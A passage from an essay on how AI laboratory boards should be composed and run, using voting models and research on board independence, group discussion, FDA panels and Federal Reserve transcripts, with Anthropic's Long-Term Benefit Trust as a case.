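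A board with an even number of directors may still suit a cautious organisation. If directors judge independently and are each right 75% of the time, a board of three has a 15.6% chance of going ahead when it should stop, and the same chance of stopping when it should go ahead. On a board of four where a tied vote means stopping, those chances are 5.1% and 26.2%. The average of the two error rates is unchanged, but the fourth director makes wrongly going ahead less likely and wrongly stopping more likely.

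An odd number of directors does little to prevent ties. If each of seven directors independently misses one vote in ten, an even number will be present about 40% of the time. Every board therefore needs a rule for ties.

#### Vacancies and recusals

Empty seats and recusals (directors stepping aside because of a conflict of interest) make a fixed quota harder to reach, as abstentions do. The table shows how much they raise the wrong-stop rate on three boards of independent directors with a competence of 0.75.

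| Votes needed | All directors vote | One missing | Two missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of five | 36.7% | 68.4% | 100% |
| Five of seven | 24.4% | 46.6% | 76.3% |
| Six of nine | 16.6% | 32.1% | 55.5% |

When every director votes, all three boards have a wrong-go rate between 1.0% and 1.6%, and the rate falls further when directors are absent. The larger boards cope much better with absences, which is probably the strongest argument for having seven or nine directors instead of five. At a laboratory whose directors invest in the same companies or used to work together, one transaction could easily disqualify two of them.

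Whether a board should lower its quota when a director is missing depends on the cost ratio *R*. With even prior odds, a three-to-one vote among the remaining four directors gives odds of 9 to 1 that the action is right. If *R* is between 3 and 9, a board of five that normally requires four votes should accept three when one director is missing. If *R* is between 9 and 27, it should still require all four votes. The board should write its quota for absences into its rules in advance.

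A vacancy affects more than the vote count when the missing director is the only one who understands the subject, or when one group appoints the directors for particular seats, as with the empty Trust seat on Anthropic's board. A charter can set a deadline for filling a seat so that nobody can gain by leaving it empty for long.

#### A new director or an outside adviser

Boards often consider adding a director because they lack specific knowledge, such as how to judge a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. They could hire an adviser instead. In the shared-source model, with a competence of 0.7 and *c* = 0.5, adding two directors to a board of five raises its accuracy from 76.8% to 78.7%. An adviser who checks the common source would match that gain by raising the source's reliability from 70% to about 74%. If the adviser raised it to 80%, the board would be right 81.8% of the time.

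An adviser also doesn't take up a seat, and the board can choose a different specialist for each question. However, advisers can't vote, call a meeting or demand documents, and management may choose or brief them. If every director then defers to the adviser, they all still depend on a single source. Hiring an adviser makes most sense for a technical question that the board can state in advance. If it needs the same expertise at nearly every meeting, or needs someone who can press an objection when management would rather move on, it should appoint a director.

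## Independence from management and from one another

A director can press an objection only if management can't easily punish or mislead them. Company law and stock exchanges partly address this by calling for *independent directors*, who have no employment or material financial ties to the company. But an independent director may still know only what executives choose to report, and may make the same mistakes as the other directors.

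### Three kinds of independence

A director has *financial independence* if their income and wealth don't depend on the company or its executives, which is roughly what the legal definition covers. A director has *independent information* if they can learn facts from a source that management doesn't control, such as an evaluator who reports directly to the board. Directors have *independent errors* if they tend to be wrong on different occasions, as Condorcet's theorem assumes.

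A board can be financially independent of management but still rely on it for information, and its members can still make the same mistakes as one another. Suppose five retired professors own no shares in a laboratory and always follow the same management paper. If the paper is right 70% of the time, so is the board, and five professors do no better than one. Access to staff and raw test results would give them independent information, but if all five trained in the same field, they might still misread the results in the same way. An executive director is not financially independent but may know about a worrying result that no outsider has heard of.

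Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to form a majority of a listed company's board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a "controlled company", a status that exempts it from this rule. The four directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects could give Anthropic an independent majority anyway, but compliance with the rule would not show what those four know or how often they are wrong about the same things.

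### How directors behave

For *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach read the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. Management presented only one option on 99% of the issues, and boards disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5%. Boards asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues and took the initiative on another 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or did not vote with the chief executive.

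The low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that these directors were passive, because chief executives may drop proposals they expect to lose. The lack of options is more worrying, because a director who sees only a motion to release a model must either approve it or confront management, even if a limited release would have satisfied everyone.

Social ties can weaken oversight even when a board passes the legal test of independence. Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim (2009) studied the boards of the 100 largest US companies and found that 87% were independent by the usual definition, but only 62% were if ties such as a shared university, home region or military service also counted. The boards that met the stricter test paid chief executives less and linked their pay and dismissal more closely to performance.

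In a larger sample, the S&P 1500, Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate (2012) found that powerful chief executives were more likely to get directors they had outside ties to. Companies with more of these ties made more acquisitions that destroyed value. To separate cause from effect, they looked at changes after a director died or retired, and found that ties to the chief executive lowered a company's value.

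Who was in charge when a director joined also matters. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) found that boards with a larger share of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office were less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance, even if those directors were legally independent. Adam D'Angelo is the only OpenAI director who joined before its chief executive took office. Anthropic has no such director, because Dario Amodei has led the company since its founding. Counting directors this way is unfair to Anthropic in one respect, since the Trust elects some of them.

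Chinese stock exchanges require companies to disclose when independent directors dissent, so researchers can see who does. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016) compared directors who voted on the same proposals between 2004 and 2012. Younger directors and those with more valuable reputations dissented more often. Dissenters later gained more directorships elsewhere and faced a lower risk of regulatory sanctions. Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna found that independent directors tended to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left, or in the 60 days before they or the chair left.

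These results suggest that directors speak up when they have little to lose or can get credit for it. The boards of AI laboratories vote in private, so a director who opposes a release usually gets no public credit and may lose the goodwill of colleagues. A board could make directors somewhat more willing to dissent by recording each dissent with its reasons and publishing the record after a fixed delay.

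### Why a strict board may learn less

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira's *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) explains how independence can reduce what a board knows. A board both advises and monitors the chief executive. If the chief executive shares information, the board can give better advice, but it is also better able to intervene. A chief executive may therefore tell a strict board less than a friendly one.

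As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose a chief executive is deciding whether to show the board an ambiguous test result. The board's advice about it is worth 3 units to the chief executive, while a blocked release is a loss of 10. If an informed board would block the release with probability *m*, the chief executive gains from sharing the result only when 3 is greater than 10*m*, so *m* must be below 30%. The chief executive would therefore share the result with a friendly board that would block the release 20% of the time, but not with a strict board that would block it half the time, so the strict board would not block the release.

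The chief executive has more reason to share the result if the board might discover it anyway. If the board has a probability *q* of doing so, the chief executive gains from sharing when 3 is greater than 10*m*(1 − *q*). The strict board hears about the result from the chief executive as long as *q* exceeds 40%, and any penalty for concealment lowers that threshold. A laboratory's board can therefore be strict and still learn of such results if evaluators and staff can reach it without going through management.

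Adams and Ferreira also consider separating advice from monitoring, as companies with two boards can. Anthropic's Trust combines the two roles. According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust selects directors and also advises the board and the company's leaders on the benefits and risks of advanced AI. Executives have a reason to be open with the trustees if they want good advice, but also a reason to hold back if they fear what the directors selected by the trustees might do.

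The best evidence on outside directors fits the theory. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, US rules required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, which forced some companies to add outsiders. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) used this change to measure the outsiders' effect on performance, which was close to zero on average. Adding outsiders improved performance where information about the company was easy to obtain and worsened it where information was hard to obtain. The researchers judged this difficulty by measures such as how many financial analysts followed a company and how much their forecasts differed.

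An unreleased AI model is hard for outside directors to learn about, because few people can interpret the tests and nobody outside the company has used the model. The study measured profits and market value, so it can't show that outsiders make a laboratory less safe. But it is a good reason to give new outside directors their own sources of information before expecting much from them. Outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory could be one such source, if they can report to directors without management's approval. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will accept such embedded evaluators even if its rivals do not.

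### Diversity of expertise and of background

Boards that want their members' errors to be independent of one another often look for people with different backgrounds. Studies of company performance give little reason to expect much from demographic diversity alone. Pletzer and colleagues (2015) combined 20 studies covering 3,097 companies and found a correlation of 0.01 between the share of women on a board and financial performance.

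Differences in training and work experience are often said to help teams more than demographic differences do. Van Dijk, van Engen and van Knippenberg (2012) combined 146 studies of teams and found that this advantage depended on how researchers measured performance. Demographically diverse teams did worse in subjective ratings but not on objective measures, and the researchers suspected that the raters were biased.

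Sheen Levine and colleagues (2014) tested shared error more directly by randomly assigning people in Southeast Asia and North America to trade in ethnically mixed or uniform markets. Prices were 58% closer to the assets' true values in the mixed markets. Traders in uniform markets placed too much confidence in one another's decisions, and so made the same mistakes. But the trading required little specialist knowledge, so ethnic diversity might help board members check one another without helping them understand a biology test.

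Expertise can also become too uniform. *When Experts Become Liabilities* (2016), by Juan Almandoz and András Tilcsik, found that local US banks with a higher proportion of bankers on the board were more likely to fail when they faced unusual uncertainty, for example because they were growing quickly. Almandoz and Tilcsik attributed this to overconfidence, fixed habits of thought and too little open disagreement. Riskier banks may also have recruited more bankers, so the study doesn't settle the cause. Still, a fast-growing bank resembles an AI laboratory more than the average company does.

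A board deciding about AI should ask what a candidate would notice that the present directors would miss. A second machine learning researcher from the same laboratory may add less than an engineer who has investigated industrial accidents, whatever their demographics.

### The shared talent pool

Such differences are hard to find among AI safety experts because so many have worked together or taken money from the same funders. Palazzolo notes that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders came from OpenAI. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, committed $30 million to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, now Anthropic's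 president.

The first five trustees of Anthropic's Trust had no financial stake in the company, but all had links to the same funder, Open Philanthropy. The trustees, whom Anthropic named in 2023, were Christiano, Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil "Buddy" Shah and Zach Robinson, the interim head of Effective Ventures US. Open Philanthropy had funded Christiano's research centre, RAND and Evidence Action, and Robinson had worked there. Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose recommendations Open Philanthropy financed. Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, was also an early investor in Anthropic.

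These links show that five trustees with no shares could still have formed their views of AI by reading the same writers and talking to the same colleagues. They aren't evidence that any trustee judged badly or did anyone a favour.

Shah is the only one of the five who remains. The former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026, when Bahl and Robinson left, but had himself left by the middle of the year. Kingston, a business ethics professor, reviewed the membership at that point and thought the Trust covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but the loss of control over AI less well. The physicist Christopher Stubbs has joined since then. Mowshowitz regards the Trust as a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

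Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. He has said publicly that he thinks the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. His appointment gave the committee a member who can challenge technical claims, but his earlier role at Anthropic's Trust makes the committee and the Trust less independent of each other.

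### Expert insiders or outsiders

Experts know which tests are weak and can tell when an answer avoids the question. Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015) found that companies manipulated their reported earnings less when independent directors with industry experience sat on the audit committee. But experts with interests of their own can do harm. Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2008) found that companies with investment bankers on their boards made worse acquisitions.

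Outsiders have less to lose by opposing the field's habits. The shared-source model roughly shows when their more independent errors make up for weaker technical knowledge. Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time and each outsider 70%. With probability *c*, all the experts follow one common source, which is right 80% of the time. The outsiders always judge independently.

| Board of five | *c* = 0.3 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.7 |
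|---|---|---|---|
| Five experts | 89.9% | 87.1% | 84.3% |
| Three experts, two outsiders | 87.6% | 85.4% | 83.3% |
| Two experts, three outsiders | 87.5% | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| Five outsiders | 83.7% | 83.7% | 83.7% |

Five experts are the best choice until *c* reaches about 0.54. Above that, two experts and three outsiders do better. A board of three experts and two outsiders is never the best of the four, because the outsiders lower its average competence but can't outvote the experts when they share an error.

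The outsiders' value depends on their independence. If the three outsiders all follow a management paper half the time, and the paper is right 70% of the time, the accuracy of the mixed board with *c* = 0.5 falls from 86.7% to 78.4%, which is worse than a single expert's. The model leaves out discussion, in which an expert might teach the outsiders or simply win them over.

A laboratory should have at least two experts on its board, preferably from different employers and schools of thought, so that the board doesn't rely on one person to interpret technical evidence. It should fill most of the other seats with outsiders and give them a budget to hire their own advisers. A small safety nonprofit can't easily find several outside experts, but it can make sure that its directors don't all have close ties to its largest funder.

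### Effective Ventures after FTX

Effective Ventures shows what can happen when a board has close ties to a major donor. The organization consisted of two linked charities, one British and one American, that housed many of the effective altruism movement's projects. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many work on AI safety. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was among the movement's largest donors until FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

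Two trustees of Effective Ventures also had roles in Bankman-Fried's philanthropy. Nick Beckstead ran the FTX Foundation, and William MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its main fund. After FTX collapsed, the boards excluded both men from decisions about it. The charities had to decide whether to keep FTX's money, how to deal with its creditors and what to tell regulators, so the exclusion covered much of the boards' most important work. Both men left in 2023.

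The remaining trustees appointed interim chief executives and hired an outside law firm to investigate. The charities eventually agreed to pay the FTX estate about $26.8 million, all that they had received from FTX entities in 2022. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, concluded in 2024 that the British trustees had acted quickly and met their legal duties.

The recusals therefore seem to have dealt with the conflict of interest. They also removed the people who knew most about FTX's giving, so the boards became more financially independent but lost information. The recusals could not correct mistakes the trustees had already made in common. Trustees without a role at FTX belonged to the same movement as Bankman-Fried, and some worked for Open Philanthropy, the charities' other main funder. A more varied board might have asked harder questions about the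 donor, though professional investors with strong reasons to ask them also missed the fraud.

Anthropic also drew on a small pool of people for its trustees. FTX and its affiliates had invested about $500 million in Anthropic. When Robinson became an Anthropic trustee in 2023, the American charity he led was still dealing with the FTX estate, which owned a large stake in Anthropic. Nothing public suggests that one role affected the other.

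A nonprofit can prepare by counting the directors who could still vote if a decision concerned its largest donor. If that number is below its quorum, it needs another director with no ties to the donor before a crisis, since a good candidate is unlikely to join during one.

### Can Anthropic's Trust act against shareholders?

Anthropic's Trust is the most ambitious attempt to make directors independent of shareholders' financial interests. Critics have long doubted that it could use its power against shareholders' wishes. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by the company's outside lawyers, described three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees could agree changes with the stockholders. They could also agree changes with the directors, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally,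 stockholders could override the trustees by a supermajority, which would increase over time.

Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe", needed because the Trust was an experiment, but did not publish the thresholds. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that anyone who read the trust agreement would see at once that the Trust had no real power. The post also warned against assuming that an AI company's actual power structure matches the one on paper. Fortune (2026) described a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but noted that investors could end it.

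According to loops, the charter in force in early October 2026 did not allow anyone to convert the Trust's special share into ordinary stock without the Trust's consent. Any power to override the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic made that agreement public on October 26, when it filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its registration statement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), so critics can now argue about the terms themselves.

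Outside investors appear from the filings to have less power than the critics feared. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, but their shares carry no general vote. The founders can outvote public shareholders, who have no say over the Trust's directors. The Trust's share does not expire.

The founders and employees look stronger, if Mowshowitz is right that together they can overrule the Trust. Employees hold a special class of shares that carry votes only on limited matters, so a dispute with the Trust could give them a say that public investors lack. This might protect the company's purpose if trustees misused their power. But the founders are also shareholders. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, worth about $21 billion at the closing price on November 20. Even after giving away the 80% each has pledged, a founder would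 keep more than $4 billion.

Investors without votes can also apply pressure through contracts. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. A long delay to a model could reduce revenue and put some of that money at risk, although Google has since reduced the amount outstanding by buying shares at the offering. Zinner notes that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

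Even a Trust that nobody could overrule would have limited means of stopping a release. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. The charter that loops read gave them advance notice of actions such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could block a release that the board favoured only by persuading their directors or replacing them in time. The long vacancy in one of the Trust's board seats suggests that replacement can be slow. Filling one of the Trust's four seats also requires an additional approval, so without cooperation the Trust may be able to fill only three of the board's seven seats.

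The Trust can probably resist outside investors, then, but probably not founders and employees who act together. The threat of removal may still make its directors more willing to oppose the founders, and its position will strengthen if enough founders leave. Its independence in the other two senses is less certain. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and existing trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Nothing public shows that the trustees can get information about the models from a source the company doesn't control. The Trust isn't publicly known to have removed a director or forced a decision that the founders opposed, so its power in a serious dispute remains untested.

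## How discussion hides and distorts information

Even when directors have their own sources, a director's knowledge helps the board only if that director shares it and the others take it into account. This often doesn't happen in discussion, and directors sometimes talk one another out of correct views.

### Hidden profiles

A *hidden profile* is a problem in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Suppose management's paper gives five directors the same four reasons to release a model, and each director also knows a different reason against it that the others don't. Each director sees four reasons for the release and one against, but together they have four for and five against. If all nine reasons are equally strong, the board should refuse the release, even though every director arrives ready to approve it.

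Talking could correct this, but facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up. If each director mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact that all five know has an 83% chance of being mentioned, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. On average, the board will hear 3.3 of the four reasons for the release and only 1.5 of the five against. Directors also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, which would further reduce the number of objections the board hears.

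Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested this account with students who met in groups of four to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read only two of A's good points but all four bad ones. The descriptions favoured B in some of these groups and split the members between B and C in others. The members of each group still had all the facts between them, and the researchers had warned everyone that other members might have different information.

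| What members read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A afterwards | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Part, favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Part, dividing members between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Discussion made the partly informed members slightly less likely to prefer the best candidate. Groups usually chose whichever candidate had the most support at the start. The researchers had expected members who disagreed about B and C to exchange facts more thoroughly and so discover that A was the best, but this did not happen. Only seven of the 38 partly informed groups chose A, and each of those seven had at least two members who favoured A from the beginning.

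Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. Groups mentioned far more shared facts than unshared ones, a difference of about two standard deviations. Groups with hidden profiles were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that mentioned a larger share of their unshared facts made better decisions. Whether groups met face to face or by computer made no difference. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, likewise found that decision quality depended only on how much unshared information the group discussed.

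These experiments don't show how often boards face hidden profiles, because the researchers designed the problems to mislead groups. When private facts support the same choice as shared ones, a group can rely on its members' first impressions. The risk is greatest when one party writes the paper that everybody reads and the bad news reaches directors separately, for example through a worried employee or an outside evaluator.

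### Cascades

In a *cascade*, people who speak or vote in turn have good reason to ignore their own evidence. Suppose five directors vote aloud, one after another, on whether a model is safe. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand.

1. The first director votes according to their own evidence.
2. The second does the same. If the second's evidence conflicts with the first vote, the two cancel out, and we can assume that the second director trusts their own.
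3. If the first two both voted "safe" but the third has evidence of danger, the third counts two pieces of evidence against one. The model is then 70% likely to be safe, so the third also votes "safe".
4. The fourth learns nothing from the third vote, which would have been "safe" whatever the third director's evidence. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and votes "safe" too, and so does the fifth.

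The first two directors are both wrong 9% of the time, and the whole board then follows them. If all five voted at once, they would be unanimously wrong only 0.2% of the time. Voting openly in turn lowers the board's overall accuracy only from 83.7% to 81.9%, because most cascades start in the right direction, but a larger board loses more accuracy. Nine directors are right 84.0% of the time instead of 90.1%, and no board that votes this way can exceed 84.5%. Open, sequential voting therefore limits accuracy much as a common source does, even though every director began with independent evidence.

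Abhijit Banerjee published this argument in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. It assumes that people reveal their conclusions but not their evidence. If the third director said, "I have seen a test that the model failed," the fourth could take that result into account.

### Polarisation

*Polarisation* means that discussion moves a group further in the direction it already leaned. Stasser and Titus's groups polarised whether they were right or wrong. Discussion raised support for A, the right choice, among fully informed students, but it also raised support for B from 61% to 75% among students whose reading favoured B.

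Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur attributed polarisation to the arguments members hear. If most members lean towards a release, most of the arguments they bring will favour it, and each member will hear some for the first time. A second explanation is that people want to hold the group's favoured view slightly more strongly than their colleagues do.

A board can be right to take a more extreme view after discussion. If five directors each lean towards calling a model safe, they should become more confident when they learn that they relied on separate evidence, but not when they all relied on the same paper. Before a board becomes more confident, it should therefore check whether the new arguments it heard rest on new evidence.

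Groups can shift towards caution as well as risk. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman (2000) ran more than 500 mock juries and found that discussion made both severe and lenient judgments of a defendant's conduct more extreme. But *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions*, which combined 126 results from 33 articles, suggests that the overall tendency is towards risk. A board that begins slightly in favour of a release should be wary if it becomes much more certain after discussion.

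### Deference to rank

Members may also follow the highest-ranking person. A junior director who doubts the chair's view must weigh the chance of changing the decision against the risk of annoying the chair. If the director stays silent, colleagues may take the silence for agreement, which makes it harder for the next doubter to speak.

In the 1950s, E. Paul Torrance gave US bomber crews a short arithmetic puzzle. Crews accepted the right answer more than nine times in ten when the pilot had it, but less than two-thirds of the time when the gunner did. Rank had some connection with flying experience but no obvious connection with the puzzle. A chief executive may likewise deserve deference about the company's finances but not about whether a safety test measures the right thing.

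New members seem especially likely to go along with others. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) found that experienced and talkative members of these US expert panels were among those most likely to vote against the majority.

### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis combined several of these ideas in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). His best-known case is the 1961 decision by President Kennedy and his advisers to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, where Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser who had opposed the plan in writing, later reproached himself for saying so little in the meetings. Janis also blamed groupthink for the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor and for the escalation of the wars in Korea and Vietnam. He contrasted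 these with the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, in which he thought similar groups had decided well.

Janis claimed that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives realistically. He argued that this is most likely when the group is isolated and under stress, its leader pushes a preferred option, and it has no methodical procedure for making decisions. Members then come to believe they are invulnerable and morally right, put pressure on doubters, keep their own doubts to themselves, and mistake silence for consent. As a result, they consider too few options and neglect risks.

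Janis's full groupthink model has done poorly in tests. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) had raters assess the group dynamics in ten of Janis's historical cases. Faulty structure and procedure predicted the pressure to agree, but closeness among members and outside threat did not. In an earlier experiment, Matie Flowers (1977) found that groups whose leaders encouraged open discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than groups whose leaders promoted their own view. The members' closeness made no difference. Roderick Kramer (1998) re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam with evidence Janis had lacked and concluded that political calculation explained much of what Janis had attributed to groupthink.

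Janis also chose cases whose outcomes he already knew, which makes it easy to find faults in the failures and overlook them in the successes. Self-censorship and leaders who push for an answer remain problems, but a board has little reason to fear friendship among its directors, and familiarity can even help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave three-person groups a crime to solve. Groups of strangers did best when every member had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when members held different clues.

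### What changed when FDA panels voted simultaneously

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts for advice on its hardest decisions about new drugs and devices. Until 2007, panel members voted aloud in turn and gave their reasons as they went. In 1999, the chair asked one member to vote first on the painkiller Vioxx, and that member admitted having hoped not to go first on such a difficult question. Since August 2007, members have voted at the same time, usually by pressing electronic buttons, and explained their votes afterwards.

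The share of unanimous votes fell sharply, but that doesn't by itself prove members had been copying each other, since experts who see the same strong evidence should agree. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) therefore uses 10,466 votes from before and after the change to build a statistical model of how members vote. In the model, each member has a private judgment, and some also take account of earlier votes. The order of the votes under the old system helps to show how many do.

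Newham and Midjord estimated that about half the members (55% of temporary members and 38% of regular ones) were willing to let earlier votes sway them. They also estimated that when members voted in turn, about 9% of votes went against the member's own judgment for this reason. Voting in turn did the most harm when private judgments were unreliable, or when members wrongly assumed that everyone before them had voted independently. Both conditions seem likely on a board that faces an unfamiliar question about AI.

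Chan and Markou, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, argue that the change also improved the discussion before the vote. Members who expect to hear others' votes can learn with little effort by waiting, but if everyone votes at once, they have to ask questions first. Using transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, they found that after the change, discussions covered a wider range of subjects, members shared speaking time more equally, and they put more questions to one another by name. The wider discussion accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity.

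Chan and Markou also checked what happened to drugs that the panels recommended and the FDA approved. A boxed warning is the most serious warning the FDA puts on a drug's label.

| | Votes in turn | Simultaneous votes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a unanimous vote | 45% | 26% |
| Drugs the panel recommended for approval | 67.2% | 72.1% |
| Approved drugs later withdrawn | 8.6% (6 of 70) | 3.4% (5 of 145) |
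| Approved without a boxed warning but given one later | 32.6% (14 of 43) | 8.8% (6 of 68) |

Panels recommended at least as many drugs as before, so the improvement did not come from greater caution. But there has been less time for the dangers of newer drugs to emerge. After Chan and Markou allowed for this, the fall in later boxed warnings was still statistically significant, but the fall in withdrawals was not. All the panels also changed how they voted at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period.

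If discussions did improve in 2007, some of the agreement that Newham and Midjord attributed to herding may have come from earlier, narrower discussions. But both explanations lead to the same advice, and simultaneous voting takes a board almost no extra time or money.

Simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of who speaks first. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined one device panel's divided votes and found that members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to be in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. This may be because early speakers had already set the terms of the discussion.

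### What changed when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, tape-recorded its meetings to help staff write the minutes. Most members believed no verbatim record survived. In October 1993 they learned that staff had kept typed transcripts for years, and the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

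Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, compared meetings in the four years before and after the discovery. Each meeting has a round on the state of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, and a round on interest rates. Greenspan opened the interest-rate round by stating his own view. In that round, the average member used 30% more words and 45% more numbers after the discovery, but asked 29% fewer questions and spoke 16% fewer times. Members seem to have replaced some of their conversation with prepared statements.

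Other things changed in those years, and the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short remarks. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members by their experience at the Federal Reserve, reasoning that newer members had more of a reputation to build. After the discovery, newer members used more numbers and covered more topics in the economic round than experienced members did, which suggests better preparation. In the policy round, they spoke less often, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language, which suggests conformity.

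The researchers think the benefit was probably at least as large as the harm, because colleagues, especially Greenspan, became more likely to take up topics that newer members had raised. But influence is only indirect evidence of better information. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) instead estimates how often members recommended the right policy between 1970 and 2008. Publishing the transcripts improved recommendations overall, although it made them worse in booms and better in recessions. Governors based in Washington conformed more, while regional bank presidents conformed less. These results depend on a model of what the right policy was, so they are moderate evidence for openness.

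### Minutes, speaking order and disclosure

A board should encourage directors to share facts before they give their verdicts. The chair can begin by asking each director for one fact or doubt that management's paper leaves out. This sets aside time for unshared information, which directors might otherwise neglect in favor of what everyone already knows. Ideally, each director will have recorded a private estimate before the meeting. After discussing the evidence, they can all vote at the same time.

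The chair and chief executive should give their opinions last, because their rank can silence others even when they know no more. Experts should explain the technical evidence early but not say how they will vote. Suppose one director is right 90% of the time and the other four 70%, and they vote aloud in turn. If the expert votes first, the others rationally follow, and the board is right 90% of the time, no more often than the expert alone. If the expert votes last, the board is right only 85.5% of the time, because the early votes may start a cascade that decides the result before the expert votes. If everyone votes simultaneously, the board is right 89.0% of the time, and the other directors can still outvote the expert.

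A board that votes on several questions, such as whether the evaluations are sound and whether the safeguards hold, should collect every ballot before announcing any result. Otherwise, directors can use the first result to guess how their colleagues will vote on the next question.

Rules for minutes should balance preparation against candour. At the Federal Reserve, signs of better preparation appeared mainly in the round members could prepare for, and signs of conformity mainly in the more spontaneous one. This suggests that a board's minutes should name directors when they present a prepared assessment or explain their final vote, but summarise the open discussion without names. Publishing the minutes years later doesn't remove the pressure to conform, as the Federal Reserve's five-year delay showed.

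Votes can be disclosed without becoming less independent. The FDA made its advisory committees vote simultaneously but kept the votes public, as Urfalino and Costa describe in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs’ Advisory Committees* (2010). A laboratory that publishes its directors' dissents after a delay could also have them vote simultaneously.

### When discussion helps

Boards still have good reason to talk before deciding. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, estimate that halving or eliminating the time FDA panels had to question the company and the agency's staff would generally have made their recommendations much less accurate. The study treats everything that members learn as public, so it measures the value of questioning presenters, not of pooling private facts. A board can apply the result directly to the time it spends questioning management and evaluators.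 Most of the panels seemed to continue until no member wanted to ask more, though a looser stopping rule would have helped some panels and harmed others.

Discussion works best when someone can demonstrate that an answer is right. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students a logic puzzle that was solved by 9% of those working alone and 75% of groups, since one member with the right answer could show the others why it was right. Some questions in a release decision can be settled this way, such as whether a test used the final version of the model. But no one can demonstrate that the remaining risk is tolerable, and on that kind of question groups tend to follow their initial majority. A chair can make discussion more productive by breaking a broad judgment into smaller questions that evidence could settle.

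Members also need different information to contribute. In the Bank of England experiment on interest rates, committees that could talk did no better than silent ones, but their members had all seen the same information about the economy. A board gains more from talking when its directors have read different reports or spoken to different staff, and when each knows who has looked into what.

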